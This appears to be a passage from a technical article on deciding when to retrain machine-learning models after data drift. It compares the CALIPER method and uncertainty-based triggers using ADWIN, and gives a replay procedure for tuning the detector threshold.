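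3. Give each earlier pair a weight of wᵢ = exp(−θrᵢ), for seven values of θ from 0 to 16. At θ = 0 all pairs count equally, and at θ = 16 only close matches have much influence.
4. Compute the effective number of matches at θ = 16, which is (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². If it is below 3(d + 1), wait for more data.
5. For each θ, use the weighted pairs to fit a linear regression and predict the latest readings. Add the size of the error to a running total for that θ.
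6. Retrain once the totals never increase from one θ to the next larger one.

For example, four pairs with weights of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as 2.2²/2.02 ≈ 2.4 effective matches. The last step is based on the idea that if close matches predict better than distant ones, the new data contains a pattern a model can learn. CALIPER checks this without trial retraining.

Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with waiting for a fixed number of new cases after each alarm. The table gives the mean squared error when ADWIN raises the alarms, averaged over forecasts 1, 15 and 30 steps ahead:

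| Data | Model | CALIPER | 128 cases | 512 cases | 2,048 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human movement | Kernel ridge regression | 8.03 | 8.81 | 15.09 | 12.49 |
| Human movement | Small neural network | 7.11 | 9.89 | 23.89 | 11.05 |
| Human movement | Transformer | 10.96 | 17.24 | 20.92 | 12.11 |
| Chemical plant (simulated) | Kernel ridge regression | 2.06 | 1.85 | 2.12 | 2.75 |
| Chemical plant (simulated) | Small neural network | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
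| Chemical plant (simulated) | Transformer | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Vehicle sensors | Kernel ridge regression | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.96 |

The amount of data collected before retraining made a large difference. With the small neural network, 512 cases gave nearly the lowest error on the chemical plant data and by far the highest on the human movement data. CALIPER had the lowest error in five of the seven rows and was close to the best in the other two. On human movement, 512 cases did worse than both 128 and 2,048 with all three models. This may be because the number of cases also affects when each new model goes into use.

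The choice of detector mattered less. With the small neural network on the human movement data, the error was 7.11 after ADWIN's alarms and 7.45 after KSWIN's.

CALIPER has its own settings, the largest θ and the factor 3 in the fourth step. Varying them had little effect on three of the four data sets, but on the human movement data the error grew when the largest θ was 18 or more.

Each measurement in the San Diego gas data consists of 128 numbers, so CALIPER would require at least 3 × 129 = 387 effective matches. UDD retrains there with only 139 new labels. CALIPER checks only whether the next readings are predictable, so it could not show whether the new data contains enough labelled examples of each gas.

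### Why uncertainty triggers have the same problems

UDD also needs a value for δ, and its entropy signal has a different scale in each task. Entropy can reach 1 bit on the electricity data but 3.32 bits on Rialto. Because part of ADWIN's cut threshold does not grow with the signal, the test is relatively more sensitive on Rialto unless the operator rescales the entropies.

Winter and colleagues set δ to 10⁻¹⁵ for Electricity, although it has the smallest range and should have needed the largest δ if scale alone determined the choice. Dependence between neighbouring electricity prices is a more likely reason for such a small value.

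Retraining the model can also change the scale of its uncertainty values. Suppose a gas classifier's entropy averages 0.41 bits with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a retrained model averages 0.30 bits on the same kind of readings. If ADWIN's window still holds 2,000 values from the old model, the drop triggers an alarm after about 360 new predictions, even though the data has not changed. UDD would then request more labels and retrain again.

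Winter and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but the effect can be large, judging by Daouk and colleagues' study of a kidney-image classifier. Adding one training image could sharply lower the classifier's best entropy threshold.

Emptying ADWIN's window after each deployment avoids such alarms, as it does when ADWIN monitors errors. An even better option is to run the new model on recent inputs that it did not train on and fill the window with those uncertainties. This needs no labels and gives ADWIN a history to compare new values with.

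Tuning δ without labels is harder. Baier and colleagues chose δ so that UDD raised one alarm in a tenth of the stream, which makes sense if that stretch contains exactly one drift. If it contains none, the rule picks a δ at which chance alone causes an alarm. The rest of the stream is 8.5 times as long, so chance would cause another eight or nine alarms there, and UDD would request about 1,200 labels for them on the gas data. If the stretch contains three drifts, the rule makes UDD too insensitive. If it contains one very large drift, many values of δ may give exactly one alarm, so the rule does not determine which to use.

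### How to tune a trigger on past data

A replay of past labelled data avoids most of these assumptions:

1. Keep the data in its original order, and set aside the latest part for a final test.
2. Replay the rest with realistic delays for labels and deployment, as Simonetto and colleagues did.
3. Try widely spaced values of δ, such as 0.1, 0.002, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, each with several amounts of retraining data.
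4. Repeat every combination with at least five random seeds.
5. For each combination, add up the errors, the cost of retraining and the cost of labels.
6. Run the simple policies: never retraining, periodic retraining at several intervals, and matched-count controls at evenly spaced and random times.
7. Test the best trigger and the best simple policy once on the data set aside at the start.

The periodic schedule should get as many tries as the trigger, or the comparison favours the trigger. The random control also needs many repeats. When Winter and colleagues retrained at seven random times on the electricity data, the standard deviation of the MCC between runs was 0.040. Averaging over 16 random schedules would reduce the standard error to about 0.01.

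Suppose a replay gives these results, with ρ = 20 and labels that cost nothing:

| δ | Retrainings | Errors | Total cost | Errors with random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 900 | 1,700 | 920 |
| 0.002 | 12 | 1,000 | 1,240 | 1,150 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | 1,300 | 1,360 | 1,320 |

The operator should choose δ = 0.002, which has the lowest total cost and leads to 150 fewer errors than retraining at random times. If retraining cost almost nothing, δ = 0.1 would be better, but its timing prevents only 20 errors, so a simple schedule would do almost as well.

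The operator can estimate the false-alarm rate by cutting a model's past errors into blocks, shuffling the blocks and running ADWIN on the result. Blocks of a few hundred values keep short bursts of errors together but break up longer trends, so most of the remaining alarms are false. If ADWIN still raises many alarms at δ = 0.002, the operator can lower δ until they are rare.

Past data may contain only one or two drifts, and a δ that suited them may not suit the next one. If several neighbouring values of δ give similar totals, a value in the middle of that range is safer than the one with the lowest total. For a trigger that monitors uncertainty, the operator should also repeat the replay after changing the type of model, since the new model's uncertainties may have a different scale.
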